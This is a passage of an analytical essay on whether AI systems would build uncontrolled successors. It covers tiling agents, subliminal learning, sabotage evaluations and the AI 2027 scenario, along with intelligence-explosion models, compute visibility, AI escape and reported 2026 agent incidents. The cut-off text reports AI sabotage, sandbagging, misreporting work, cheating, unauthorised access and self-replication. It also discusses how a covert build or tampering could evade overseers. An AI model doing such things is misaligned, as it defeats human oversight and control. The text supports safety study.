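Some researchers have asked whether an AI could, at least in principle, be certain about its successor. They use the term "tiling agent" for an agent that makes similar or slightly better versions of itself, which then do the same. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* asks how the original agent can trust its successors to keep goals similar to its own. In a purely logical setting, that trust would mean having a formal proof.

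In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff identified an obstacle to an AI building a successor that it might not control. *Walkthrough of the Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* is a less technical introduction to the paper.

1. A parent agent takes an action only if it can prove, in some formal system $T$, that the action is safe.
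2. It considers building a child that follows the same rule and uses the same system $T$.
3. Building the child is itself an action, so the parent must first prove that whatever the child does will be safe. It can't check the child's actions one by one, because it doesn't know what situations the child will meet. It has to argue that the child acts only on proofs in $T$, and that whatever $T$ proves is true.
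4. The parent can't prove that last part within $T$.

The reason is a result in logic, Löb's theorem. Write $\Box P$ for "$T$ proves $P$". The theorem holds that

$$\text{if } T \vdash (\Box P \rightarrow P), \text{ then } T \vdash P.$$

In words, if $T$ can prove "if $T$ proves $P$, then $P$ is true", then $T$ can already prove $P$. Suppose $T$ could prove the quoted claim for every statement $P$. Then it could prove it for the false statement $0 = 1$, and by the theorem it would prove $0 = 1$. A consistent system therefore cannot prove the quoted claim for every statement.

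The parent can approve a child that uses a weaker system that $T$ can prove sound. But the child then has to give the grandchild an even weaker one, so a line of agents that was supposed to become more powerful would lose some reasoning power with each generation. This problem arises even if the child reasons exactly as the parent does.

Later work has made some progress but has not given a general answer. Fallenstein and Soares, in *Vingean Reflection*, treat the wider problem of how an agent can reason reliably about future versions of itself that are far more intelligent. *A simple model of the Löbstacle* studies a toy game in which each agent in a chain can quit, continue or cause an explosion. An agent can trust the next one if it considers its options in a convenient order, but not if it has to consider the explosion too early, so this isn't a robust solution. Amin, in *A Rational Defense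 of Reasonable Reflection*, more modestly proposes accepting a self-modification only if it comes with a proof. People could then establish particular properties of a system that changes itself, which would be useful, but some properties are much easier to state than others, and "this program never writes to that file" is much easier to state than "this program has my goals".

It's unclear how much the obstacle matters in practice. A commenter on *Seeking Collaborators*, a post about this research, thinks the work is important for AI that improves itself all the way to superintelligence, but would rather keep one level of the learning algorithm fixed to avoid some of the difficulty. Today's language models act without waiting for proofs, and so do people when they hire a colleague. An AI that accepted a 99% chance of keeping its goals could build a successor without first proving that it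 would keep them.

It would have more reason to hesitate over a long series. If each of 100 successors independently kept its maker's goals with a probability of 99%, the chance that the original goals survived to the end would be

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37.$$

That gives Salib some support, because an AI that plans many steps ahead needs much more confidence in each step than an AI that plans only one.

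### People already order the work

All of this matters only if the AI makes the decision, which at present it doesn't. Claude and OpenAI's agents do AI research because Anthropic and OpenAI assign it to them. They don't need a drive to improve themselves, or even to understand that they are helping to build their replacements. Salib acknowledges that people might use narrow systems that are unaware of their own situation to improve AI. He calls this a serious danger but leaves it outside his argument.

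Research on self-improving agents shows that an agent's wishes have little to do with whether it builds a successor it might not control. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues describe coding agents that edit their own code. The procedures they examine favour modified versions with higher scores on a software benchmark. They argue that a high score is a poor guide to how well a version will improve itself. The score also doesn't measure whether a version still has its predecessor's goals.

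Salib's three abilities have arrived in roughly the order he expected. Models could explain the risk of misaligned AI before they became good at AI research, and nobody has solved alignment. But the models still do the research when asked, which suggests that being able to explain a danger doesn't mean a model will act on it. This doesn't refute his prediction of a plateau, because he made it conditional on the AIs having a say, and today's models are not yet as capable as the AIs he had in mind.

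A cautious AI that was ordered to build a successor could stop the project only by refusing or by secretly sabotaging the work. If it refused, its owners could retrain it or use another model. Salib imagines AIs that secretly corrupt researchers' data, add bugs to their code, damage their hardware and produce false results that lead nowhere, and he counts this as a way AIs might save people from themselves. But an AI that could do all that undetected would already be beyond its overseers' control, and they would have to hope that its interests kept matching theirs.

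*AI 2027*, a fictional month-by-month scenario, is the best-known worked example of an AI that builds a successor on people's orders while pursuing a secret aim of its own. In it, a company named OpenBrain has a model, Agent-3, that sincerely tries to give the next model, Agent-4, the goals in the Spec, the company's statement of how its models should behave. Agent-3 fails for much the same reasons as the human staff, since it can't tell well enough whether it has succeeded. Training leaves Agent-4 with the goals of succeeding at tasks and advancing AI research, and it treats everything else as a constraint, like a chief executive who puts up with regulations.

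OpenBrain then has Agent-4 design Agent-5. Agent-4 holds back on research that would lead to its replacement, as Salib would predict, and plans to make Agent-5 loyal to itself while it appears loyal to the Spec. Agent-4 is partly caught when Agent-3 notices that it does better on some alignment tasks when somebody adds random noise to its workings, which suggests it had been using part of its ability to spoil them. The evidence is circumstantial and a Chinese rival is two months behind, so in one of the story's two endings a committee votes 6–4 to carry on.

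In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 faces the problem Salib describes. It starts with the same limits as people, including little knowledge of how an AI's goals work, and it can't easily tell which of its own many goals are real values and which are habits. But it has 300,000 copies working at 60 times human speed, and it doesn't try to pass on all its goals. It builds Agent-5 around the single aim of making the world safe for Agent-4 and leaves the details for later. The company keeps using its older models, including Agent-4, to monitor Agent-5.

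AI 2027 is a story, and its authors say they aren't particularly attached to it. It compares guessing such an AI's strategy to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. The story can't show that any of this is likely, but it does expose a weak point in Salib's forecast. Agent-4 follows his third order exactly, and the plateau lasts about two months, from September to November 2027. Salib expected people and AIs of similar ability to work on alignment on fairly even terms, but the terms aren't even if the AIs are hundreds of thousands of fast copies. He partly concedes this in a footnote, warning that people could waste the plateau by running millions of human-level AIs that freely coordinate.

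### Do present models shape the models they help to build?

A model could influence its successor by accident or on purpose, and researchers have looked for both.

The best-known evidence of accidental influence is *Subliminal Learning* (2025), in which Cloud and colleagues told a "teacher" model to love a particular animal, such as the cat, and had it continue lists of numbers. They then trained a "student" model on the numbers, which contained no reference to the animal. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes named the teacher's. If this happens generally, an AI that writes training data for its successor might pass on its quirks without anyone noticing, and perhaps without planning to.

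A later study, *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), makes the effect look less alarming. The researchers repeated the experiment on small models with public weights, using 10,000 filtered examples for each training set. When they used wolves, a student's answers named the animal 8.9% of the time before training and up to 50.4% after it. The figure reached 97.9% with an opening instruction that identified the student as ChatGPT. But the effect largely disappeared when the opening instruction in the test differed from the one in training. It also depended on LoRA, a method that saves computing power by training a small add-on and leaving the model's own weights unchanged. The effect was strongest with an add-on of a certain size and vanished when the researchers trained all the weights.

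So this channel is too fragile for an AI to rely on, and it probably matters little when a developer trains a whole new model. But Nief and colleagues couldn't test everything. Cloud's team had found stronger and more consistent effects in OpenAI's models, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how its training service works. A preference for an animal is also a much simpler thing to pass on than a goal.

The most worrying evidence on deliberate influence comes from an Anthropic study of November 2025. It concerned reward hacking, in which a model collects its reward without doing what the developers wanted. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that the researchers gave a model hints about how to cheat and then trained it in real programming environments. Models that learned to cheat could also drift into deception and sabotage, including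 sabotage of safety research, although nobody had trained them to do so. Strict instructions against cheating made this drift more likely, perhaps because a model rewarded for breaking an explicit rule learns that it is the kind of system that breaks rules. The study shows that ordinary training can produce a model that commits sabotage, but it doesn't show that this usually happens, because the researchers supplied the hints.

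In 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute looked for the same behaviour in models that companies had built for use. Its paper *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes 297 scenarios in which a model acts as a research agent inside an AI company. Some tasks involve adjusting the behaviour and autonomy of hypothetical future models, and in some the research would threaten the continued operation of the model being tested, which comes close to a direct test of Salib's idea. None of the four Claude models sabotaged the work unprompted. Earlier models had often refused to help with such research, but the two newest, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, almost never refused.

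This is encouraging, but if the 297 scenarios count as independent trials, finding no sabotage in them is still compatible with a true rate of about 1% (the usual rule of thumb is three divided by the number of trials). That rate would mean many sabotaged tasks at a company whose agents do thousands.

The institute also tested whether models would continue sabotage that had already begun. It showed each model a record, supposedly of its own earlier reasoning and actions, in which it had started to undermine the research. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage 7% of the time, Sonnet 4.6 4% and Opus 4.6 3%, while Opus 4.7 never did. Of the cases where the record included reasoning about sabotage and Mythos Preview carried on, it presented the work as more innocent than its private reasoning showed in 65%. For Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 the figure was 5–8%. UK AISI doesn't know why. A model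 would rarely be in this position in real use, but it could happen if it took over a task from another model that had misbehaved.

The more serious difficulty is that a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. All the models could reliably tell these scenarios from real use when the testers asked them to.

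## How quickly could one successor follow another?

Step 3 of the argument is that a successor will be ready before people can control it. This depends partly on how long each successor takes to make, and on whether that time shrinks as the successors do more of the research. If each AI makes the next one faster, people might have a year to study the first but only a week to study the tenth. But if each improvement is harder to find than the last, progress could slow no matter how clever the systems are.

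### A simple feedback model

A model with only two quantities is enough to show what the outcome depends on. Let $Q$ be the quality of AI software, meaning how much a developer can get out of a fixed set of chips, and let $I$ be the total research that has gone into it so far. Suppose that

$$Q = I^{r}.$$

Each time total research doubles, software quality doubles $r$ times. At $r = 1.2$, for example, doubling the research makes software about 2.3 times as good. Suppose also that AI systems do all the research, and that they do it twice as fast when their software is twice as good.

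After each doubling of quality, the next doubling takes $2^{1/r}$ times as much research as the last one did, but the AI gets through research at twice the speed. The next doubling therefore takes

$$\frac{2^{1/r}}{2} = 2^{(1-r)/r}$$

times as long as the last. If $r$ is above 1, the doublings get shorter, and if it is below 1, they get longer. Here is what happens when the first doubling takes four months and the process runs for ten doublings, which makes the software about a thousand times better.

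| $r$ | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings | Time for the tenth alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 times | 13 months | 5 days |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 25 months | 6 weeks |
| 1 | the same | 40 months | 4 months |
| 0.7 | 1.35 times | 214 months | 58 months |

The four months and the ten doublings are only illustrative. The example matters because it shows how sensitive the result is to $r$. If $r$ is 0.7 instead of 1.2, the process takes almost eighteen years instead of two.

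### How large is r?

If software quality and research effort both grow steadily, $r$ is the growth rate of quality divided by the growth rate of effort. In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) looked at how fast research has improved AI algorithms. They concluded that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns, which in this model means $r$ could well be above 1.

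Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between about 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research, according to 董's *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, a Chinese news report on their paper. With the same four-month start, ten doublings would take 25 months at the low end and 14 at the high end. Eth and Davidson also co-wrote the paper, so it isn't an independent check on their view.

The data behind such estimates are poor. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill attribute the disagreement among experts mainly to flawed data and models. For instance, researchers have measured research effort on language models by counting papers on natural language processing, which leaves out ideas from other parts of AI. If the omitted work grew faster than the work they counted, their estimate of $r$ is too high.

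Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, set $r$ at about 1, because they take both algorithmic efficiency and research effort to have roughly tripled each year. But in the studies they list, estimates of the yearly gain in efficiency range from 2.5-fold, for pre-training at the largest scale, to tenfold, for the whole process of making a model. If effort triples each year, a 2.5-fold gain implies an $r$ of 0.83, and ten doublings would take almost seven years. With a tenfold gain, $r$ would be 2.1 and they would take 13 months. So the evidence on $r$ doesn't yet show even whether successive doublings would get shorter or longer.

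### Generations are not doublings

For any $r$ above 1, quality in the simple model becomes infinite after a finite time, which is less than 14 months when $r = 2$. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) doubts that anyone in the field believes this will happen. Researchers who use such equations usually expect them to stop matching reality before then.

Ord also shows that the equations exaggerate because, in them, every small discovery speeds up research at once. But a better way to train models has no effect on the AI doing the research until somebody trains a model with it. "Generation time" is his term for how long one round of discovery and training takes. It differs from the doubling time, since one generation could bring a small improvement or several doublings.

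Ord proves that capability can't become infinite by a fixed date unless generation times shrink towards zero quickly enough. If the first generation takes two years and each later one takes half as long as its predecessor, infinitely many generations fit into four years. If generations instead take one year, half a year, a third of a year and so on, their total length grows without limit. If generation times have any minimum, even a week, capability stays finite at every date, no matter how much each generation adds. Progress could still be faster than exponential, because each new model could be a larger jump than the one before.

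The shortest possible generation depends on what the AI is improving. Ord's examples include the software around a model, the model's weights, its pre-training and the design of chips. An AI might rewrite the software around itself in an afternoon, but it would have to wait for a factory to make a better chip.

Training a large model from scratch takes months, which Eth and Davidson treat as a serious obstacle but not a decisive one. Better algorithms have made training more efficient in the past, and Eth and Davidson suggest that developers could use such gains to make training runs progressively shorter. That seems right up to a point, though Ord expects training times to reach a minimum eventually. Developers also have to trade speed against capability, because doubling the efficiency of training lets them train the same model in half the time or a better model in the same time, but not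 both.

### Can more thinking replace more compute?

The simple model also assumes that research consists only of thinking. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas, and most ideas fail. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a contest to speed up the training of a small language model, in which 82 improvements together made training 33 times faster. Two of the most active contributors told METR that they had spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work.

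Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure whether research labour can replace compute. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, and estimated the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, from how the firms' mix of staff and compute changed as chips became cheaper relative to wages. If $\sigma$ is above 1, a firm can make up for scarce compute with more thought, for example by designing its experiments better. If it is below 1, extra thought helps only up to a limit set by the amount of compute. If it is zero, extra thought achieves nothing without extra compute.

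The paper's baseline estimate was $\sigma = 2.58$, which would make compute fairly easy to replace. Its alternative estimate was $-0.10$, which is impossible in the theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which compute couldn't be replaced at all.

The two specifications differ in what they assume a researcher needs from compute. In the baseline, a researcher needs computing operations. These became much cheaper, and the firms spent a growing share of their research money on them, as buyers do when they can substitute a cheap thing for an expensive one. In the alternative, a researcher needs experiments close to the size of the largest current model. The largest models grew faster than chips became cheaper, so the price of each experiment rose, even relative to wages. The firms still spent a growing share of their research money on experiments, which suggests that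 they couldn't do without them.

Whitfill and Wu's data can't show which version is correct, and they don't claim to know. They had 27 observations from four firms. They also lacked figures for research compute, so they assumed that every firm in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training. As a result, the number of full-size experiments a firm could run never changes in their data, which makes it hard to estimate the effect of changing it. The assumed ratio may also be far too low. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development compute in 2024 on experiments and 10% on final training runs.

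The disagreement is about whether small experiments predict what happens in large models. If they do, an AI can learn most of what it needs from them. If they don't, better algorithms may not help much. Whitfill and Wu point out that an algorithm that makes experiments more efficient also makes the next frontier model more powerful by the same factor, so the firm can run no more experiments at frontier scale than before. An AI that was much better than people at extrapolating from small experiments could escape this limit, but Whitfill and Wu's data end before AI contributed much to research, so the data can't show whether an AI would be that much better.

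### Chips and the slowest step

More chips would ease the shortage, and AI companies are buying them as fast as they can. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months. That is very fast for heavy industry but much slower than software that doubles in quality every few weeks, so a rapid feedback loop would have to run largely on the chips that existed when it started. Limits on electricity and land could slow the growth in capacity further, since local opposition in the United States led to the cancellation of at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

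Some algorithms also work only at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only if training compute grows too. In that case, even a brilliant automated researcher at a company with a fixed number of chips would soon run out of useful things to discover.

Even with enough compute, the part of the work that AI does worst could limit the speed of progress. Suppose two parts of the training process each use half the compute, and AI makes one of them a hundred times more efficient. Total compute use falls by only about half, because the other part still needs as much as before. Cunningham and colleagues expect such bottlenecks to produce growth spurts, in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls. Some parts also have little room for improvement. If low-level code already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity, no researcher,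 however intelligent, can make it more than twice as fast.

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps to pick apples, and note that many observers think AI is still picking only the low-hanging fruit. But more capable AI may reach the higher fruit. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this possibility by assuming that technical progress both gives the developer more AI research for each unit of compute and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. A task that holds up one generation of AI might therefore be one that the next generation can handle. The model leaves out shortages of compute, so it doesn't show whether a developer with capable enough AI would run into those instead.

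An acceleration could also be real but limited to some abilities. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the abilities that help an AI improve algorithms from the broader ones that matter in the rest of the economy. If only the first kind accelerated, successors would arrive faster, but some of the abilities that matter for control would not improve as quickly.

### Is the loop strong enough yet?

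In the most careful current estimate, Cunningham and colleagues ask under what conditions AI progress would speed up even if the number of researchers and chips stopped growing, which they call a self-sustaining acceleration. In the simple model, this happens whenever $r$ is above 1, but only because the model assumes that doubling software quality doubles the amount of research, an assumption they try to replace with data.

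They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Judging by past models, doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. When $r$ is 1, the loop sustains itself only if those 4.5 points also double the amount of research, which is about 15% more research per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

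The actual gain is probably smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers. Even if Anthropic's staff were right in the later survey that AI had made them four times as productive, the gain would average only about 9% per point.

This loop has a little under 60% of the strength it would need to keep doublings from slowing on its own. In the simple model, if staff and chips stopped growing, each doubling would take about 35% longer than the last, much as in the bottom row of the table. Real progress hasn't slowed like that because both have kept growing.

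However, the 9% is an average over a period in which AI went from barely useful to writing most of the code. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight of the 16 points, the figure for those eight would be about 17%, which is above the threshold. Nobody outside the companies can check how the gain was spread. Cunningham and colleagues say that the return has been rising and that their model doesn't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon. They also cite OpenAI's July 2026 report that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months.

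Chan and colleagues sound much more alarmed, but they mostly describe a later moment, after AI has taken over AI research completely. Today a few thousand people work on frontier models. Full automation could add the equivalent of millions more, because AI systems can run as many copies at once. According to 董, Chan and colleagues calculate that the pace of progress could then increase tenfold within about a year and a half, if research effort keeps yielding as much progress as it has in the past. A year's progress at today's rate would then take about five weeks. The simple model gives nearly the same result with $r = 1.5$ and a first doubling of four months, reaching ten times the initial pace after about 17 months.

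That calculation depends on $r$, which is uncertain. Chan and colleagues call the evidence preliminary, though they think the feedback could overcome both diminishing returns and tasks that are hard to automate. Their conclusion about a fully automated laboratory is consistent with Cunningham's estimate that today's loop is too weak.

Economic feedback could add to the pace. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulates a world in which AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, and the extra output pays for more research. Growth in the simulation becomes infinite within six years, and bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation spreads fast enough. Ord's proof is a good reason not to take the infinity literally. Still, the simulation suggests that a shortage of chips may be temporary if AI earns enough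 to pay for new ones. Six years would leave far more time to react than a loop that runs on software alone would.

Forecasters surveyed in August 2025 thought a dramatic acceleration was unlikely but plausible. Cunningham and colleagues report that the median expert gave a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster 8%, that effective compute (computing power multiplied by software efficiency) would grow three times as fast by 2029. These forecasts are more than a year old, and AI's role in research has grown a great deal since.

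### The months between one model and the next

The gap between releases is a poor measure of how much time people have, because companies often release small updates. A better measure is how long it would later take to make the same amount of progress that takes six months today.

If the loop stays as weak as Cunningham and colleagues estimate, and the numbers of staff and chips keep growing at their recent rates, the next successor would still take about six months. It would take longer if that growth slowed.

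In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden guess that there is about a 60% chance that full automation would fit more than three years of progress into less than one. Six months of progress at today's pace would then take less than two months on average. They give about a 20% chance to more than ten years of progress in less than one, in which case the same six months of progress would take under three weeks. Chan and colleagues' figures also imply two or three weeks, but only after about a year and a half of acceleration.

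In every version where the pace keeps rising, most of the available time comes at the beginning. At $r = 2$, the first three of the ten doublings take up two thirds of the 13 months. Anyone who planned to work out how to control the systems along the way would have to do most of that work while they were still only a few times better than at the start.

A minimum length for training runs would change this pattern. Suppose $r$ is 2, but the AI's discoveries come into use only when it finishes a new model, every three months. It then needs seven generations, or 21 months, to become a thousand times better. Its overseers get three months with each model, but their job gets harder each time, because the first successor is about one and a half times as good as the original and the seventh is 11 times as good as the sixth. Ord warns that such jumps would deprive society of the chance to learn from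 the harm done by systems of intermediate power.

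## Could people notice the work and cut it off in time?

Every build takes some time, and until it is finished people may be able to stop it. In the inside version of step 4, where an AI is the builder and its own overseers must stop it, prevention works if

$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{act}} < t_{\text{build}}.$$

The time to notice runs from the start of the build until an overseer understands that something is wrong. The time to decide runs from then until someone with authority orders a stop, and the time to act runs from that order until the chips stop.

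Suppose overseers need ten days to notice an unauthorised training run, seven to agree on what to do and three to shut it down, for a total of 20 days. If the AI is training a large model from scratch over 90 days, they stop it with 70 days left. If it is improving an existing model with two weeks of post-training, the successor is ready six days before they can shut the run down. If successors start to arrive faster, as the last section considered, a team that was quick enough to stop the first one may be too slow to stop the third.

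The deadline for stopping a successor can fall before or after the build ends. If the finished weights are only on one company's disks and nobody has run them, the staff can still delete them. But the deadline comes earlier if the builder copies a half-trained successor to another site. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore ask whether people can recognise a dangerous process and act while intervention still works. They add that even AIs that don't surpass people at everything can make this difficult if there are enough of them.

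### What a frontier build needs

To measure the size of a frontier training run, analysts often count chips in units of the H100, an Nvidia chip that can do about $2 \times 10^{15}$ simple operations a second. If 100,000 of them run at 40% of that speed for 90 days, they do about

$$10^5 \times 0.4 \times (2 \times 10^{15}) \times (7.8 \times 10^{6}) \approx 6 \times 10^{26}$$

operations, where the last factor on the left is the number of seconds in 90 days. Each chip draws roughly 1.3 kilowatts, including its share of the server, so the whole run draws about 130 megawatts (MW). That is about a sixth of what the city of San Diego uses on average.

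The largest sites are several times bigger. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the New Carlisle site, which Anthropic and Amazon share, at about 1,037 MW in November 2026, followed by Colossus 2 at 946 MW and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene at 824 MW. Epoch AI expects about 80% of these estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. It also reports that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

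A site like this is hard to hide. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* uses satellite images and building permits to track the construction of such sites, which can take less than two years from empty land to operation. When Epoch's researchers don't know which chips a site uses, they can often infer its power capacity from the visible cooling equipment. If a research institute can do this with mostly public evidence, a government that can also question chip suppliers and electricity companies should do better. An AI that wanted its own secret site would need builders, suppliers and an electricity company to connect it to the grid, and it would have to keep all of them from asking who the customer was.

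Using chips that are already installed would be much easier. A satellite image shows a building and its cooling equipment but not what the chips are computing, and one site can run many jobs for many users. *Largest AI Data Center*, another Epoch AI analysis, estimates that its dataset covered only 26% of the world's AI computing capacity in March 2026, or 5.2 million H100-equivalents out of 20.2 million. Epoch AI looked for the largest sites first, so it probably hasn't missed many very large ones. But 15 million H100-equivalents are outside the dataset, and a run on 100,000 would use less than 1% of them. Epoch AI also says that sites under 100 MW are harder to find. The run described above would need a site only slightly larger than that, and newer chips would do the same work with less power.

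The scale of a frontier build makes it very hard to construct one in secret today. It also makes a secret training run hard, because each chip has an owner who expects to be paid for its use. But outside observers can't rule out a secret training run, because that requires the owner to check the jobs running on the chips.

### When the company orders the build

If a company tells its AI to help build a successor, everyone involved knows about the build from the first day. The company supplies the chips, electricity, data, weights and months of running time. Its executives can stop the run, and so can the owner of the hardware, which is sometimes another company. For example, Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI as the owner of the Colossus 1 data centre and Anthropic as its user.

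A government can also step in, though so far the American government has mainly done so when models are about to be released. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that in June the White House banned Anthropic from releasing its models to people who weren't US citizens, and later told OpenAI to pause the release of more powerful models. As the newspaper describes them, neither order stopped a company from using the models internally, where they would help build the next ones.

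If people ordered the AI to build the successor, overseers may instead need time to notice that it is tampering with the work, for instance by changing training data so that the successor shares its goals. Chip inventories and electricity bills won't reveal this, because a tampered run uses the same resources as a normal one. Scribner (2026), in *What "RSI" means*, cites an OpenAI employee who said the company had largely automated the training of new experimental models. People direct the experiments, but AI systems run them and correct much of their own work. A harmful change would be one among many legitimate changes, most of them made by AI systems.

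OpenAI's account of Internal Model 1, which it trained in May and June 2026 and didn't intend to release, shows how a training run can go wrong while people are watching it for other reasons. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that, during a run that contributed to the model, agents increasingly looked for hidden files and tested the limits of their tools to cheat on tasks, and that training then reinforced this behaviour. OpenAI found the trend only afterwards, when it searched the records with better monitoring. As far as anyone knows, nobody had sabotaged the run. The signs were in the records during the build, so a better monitor might have caught them in time, although a builder deliberately hiding its work would leave fewer signs.

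### When an AI uses the company's compute for its own build

An AI working inside a company already has much of what it would need to build a successor without authorization. It can reach training code and data, and perhaps the weights of the model it wants to improve, but it lacks permission to use the chips. The staff who run the cluster can see which jobs are using it, and researchers whose experiments are waiting in the queue have good reason to ask what is holding them up.

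How well these people can protect the company depends on how much compute the build takes. Suppose the company has 500,000 chips and the AI can divert 1% of them without anyone asking questions. The frontier run described earlier takes nine million chip-days (100,000 chips for 90 days). With 5,000 chips, the AI would need 1,800 days, or almost five years, and somebody would probably notice. But if it could build a stronger successor by post-training an existing model with 1% as much compute (90,000 chip-days), it would finish in 18 days, and the overseers in the opening example, who need 20 days, would be too late.

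A job of that size could also be hard to tell from normal research. A company that spends most of its research compute on experiments has many runs going at once. Most differ from earlier runs, and some fail or change direction. If AI agents also start and monitor many of the runs, a person has to check whether each one has a legitimate purpose, and the easiest way to do that is to ask the agents.

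The Hugging Face incident included something similar on a smaller scale. OpenAI found that its agents pooled their work and computing power across separate evaluations, sometimes for aims unrelated to their own tasks. They also gained administrator access to one of the company's research clusters. They didn't train anything. Their shared message board was so busy that an internal service failed on 4 July, which is one of the ways OpenAI found out something was wrong. An AI that avoided overloading anything would be harder to notice.

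Daniel O'Connell, co-founder of the AI testing firm EquiStamp, compares the overseers to five-year-olds keeping another child away from the cookies. In Cybernews' *AI builds its own successors*, he grants that they might succeed for now, but he expects the other child to grow up and find a way they could never have imagined. The comparison leaves out that overseers can improve too, by getting better tools such as AI monitors. The question is whether those tools improve as quickly as the systems they monitor.

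### When an AI works from outside

An AI that has left its owner's computers needs model weights (its own or another model's), chips, money, data and a place to keep running. To train a frontier model from scratch, it would have to rent or steal an enormous number of chips. At an illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour, the 90-day run would cost about $430 million. Cloud companies would see an unusually large customer, banks would see the payments, and any of them could cut it off. Spreading the chips over many providers would attract less attention, but the run would take longer because training works much better when chips can exchange results quickly.

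An AI with copies running at several providers is harder for people to stop than one inside a single company, because no single person can switch everything off. A provider in one country might react within an hour while a provider in another doesn't respond. If copies are running in 20 places, stopping 19 of them may only delay the AI. Thomas Cao, a professor of technology policy at Tufts University, tells Cybernews that his worst case is an AI publishing the weights of a powerful closed model, which anyone could then download and run.

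Whether an AI could get this far depends partly on self-replication, the ability to set up working copies of itself on other machines without human help. The UK's AI Security Institute tests the component skills separately, such as obtaining money and compute, copying weights, and keeping a copy running. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), the institute says that success on these tests rose from about 5% for models of 2023 to about 60% for those of 2025. The tests took place in simplified, controlled settings, and the institute judged that models were still unlikely to succeed in real conditions. An AI that often succeeds at each skill separately may also fail to do them all in a row. If it needed five skills and had an independent 60% chance with each, it would succeed at all five only about 8% of the time.

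These results are a year old, and the incidents of 2026 make the caveat about real conditions less comforting. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents. As far as is publicly known, those agents weren't trying to copy themselves, but they operated on real outside systems, sometimes for days. Even so, running a model takes far fewer chips than training it, so an AI could become able to survive outside its company well before it could build a frontier successor there.

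### How quickly the compute needed falls

People can rely less each year on a build's size to reveal it, because better algorithms reach the same ability with less compute. Cunningham and colleagues collected estimates of the yearly gain that range from 2.5-fold to tenfold, and their own is about threefold. How long a build stays visible depends heavily on which estimate is right. The table shows how many H100s a run would need in later years to match the ability of today's 100,000-chip run, if every run lasts 90 days.

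| Yearly gain in efficiency | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 40,000 chips | 16,000 chips | 6,400 chips |
| 3-fold | 33,000 chips | 11,000 chips | 3,700 chips |
| 10-fold | 10,000 chips | 1,000 chips | 100 chips |

After three years, the rent at $2 per chip-hour would be about $28 million at the slowest rate and about $430,000 at the fastest. The project would still need a lot of money and hardware at the slowest rate. At the fastest, a medium-sized business could pay for it, and satellites wouldn't find the chips. The lowest and highest estimates don't cover the same stages of making a model, so they aren't strictly comparable. A hidden builder would also have to know the better algorithms, and companies keep many of them secret.

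A builder that starts from public weights can skip pre-training. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best models with public weights were on average about three months behind the best models of any kind, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the lag at less than a year. The measured gap depends on the tests used, and developers of open models may aim at well-known benchmarks more than at the long tasks that matter here. Even with a one-year lag, an AI outside its company could download a model close to last year's frontier and use its compute to improve it. OpenAI expects many outside models, including open ones, to soon match the capabilities that its agents showed in the Hugging Face incident.

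In three years, 6,400 chips might reproduce today's best model, but by then the largest companies would have used the same improved algorithms on far more chips, so a hidden builder would probably still be behind. How much that lag helps depends on what makes a system dangerous. If an AI can defeat ordinary security once it reaches some fixed level of ability, small groups of chips will eventually be enough to build one. But if defenders with stronger AI can keep raising the level an attacker needs, a builder that stays three years behind may remain containable.

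### How long overseers took in 2026

In 2026, OpenAI's agents did things that nobody had authorised, though they weren't building successors. The company has published dates that show how long it took to react. The most detailed record, from OpenAI's incident report, concerns Hugging Face.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent use an unauthorised message board and reach the internet | The leaders who handled the July incident did not know how significant this was |
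| 27 June | Security software raised an alert about activity in the research environment | On-call staff linked it to a cybersecurity test and advised that the test need not stop |
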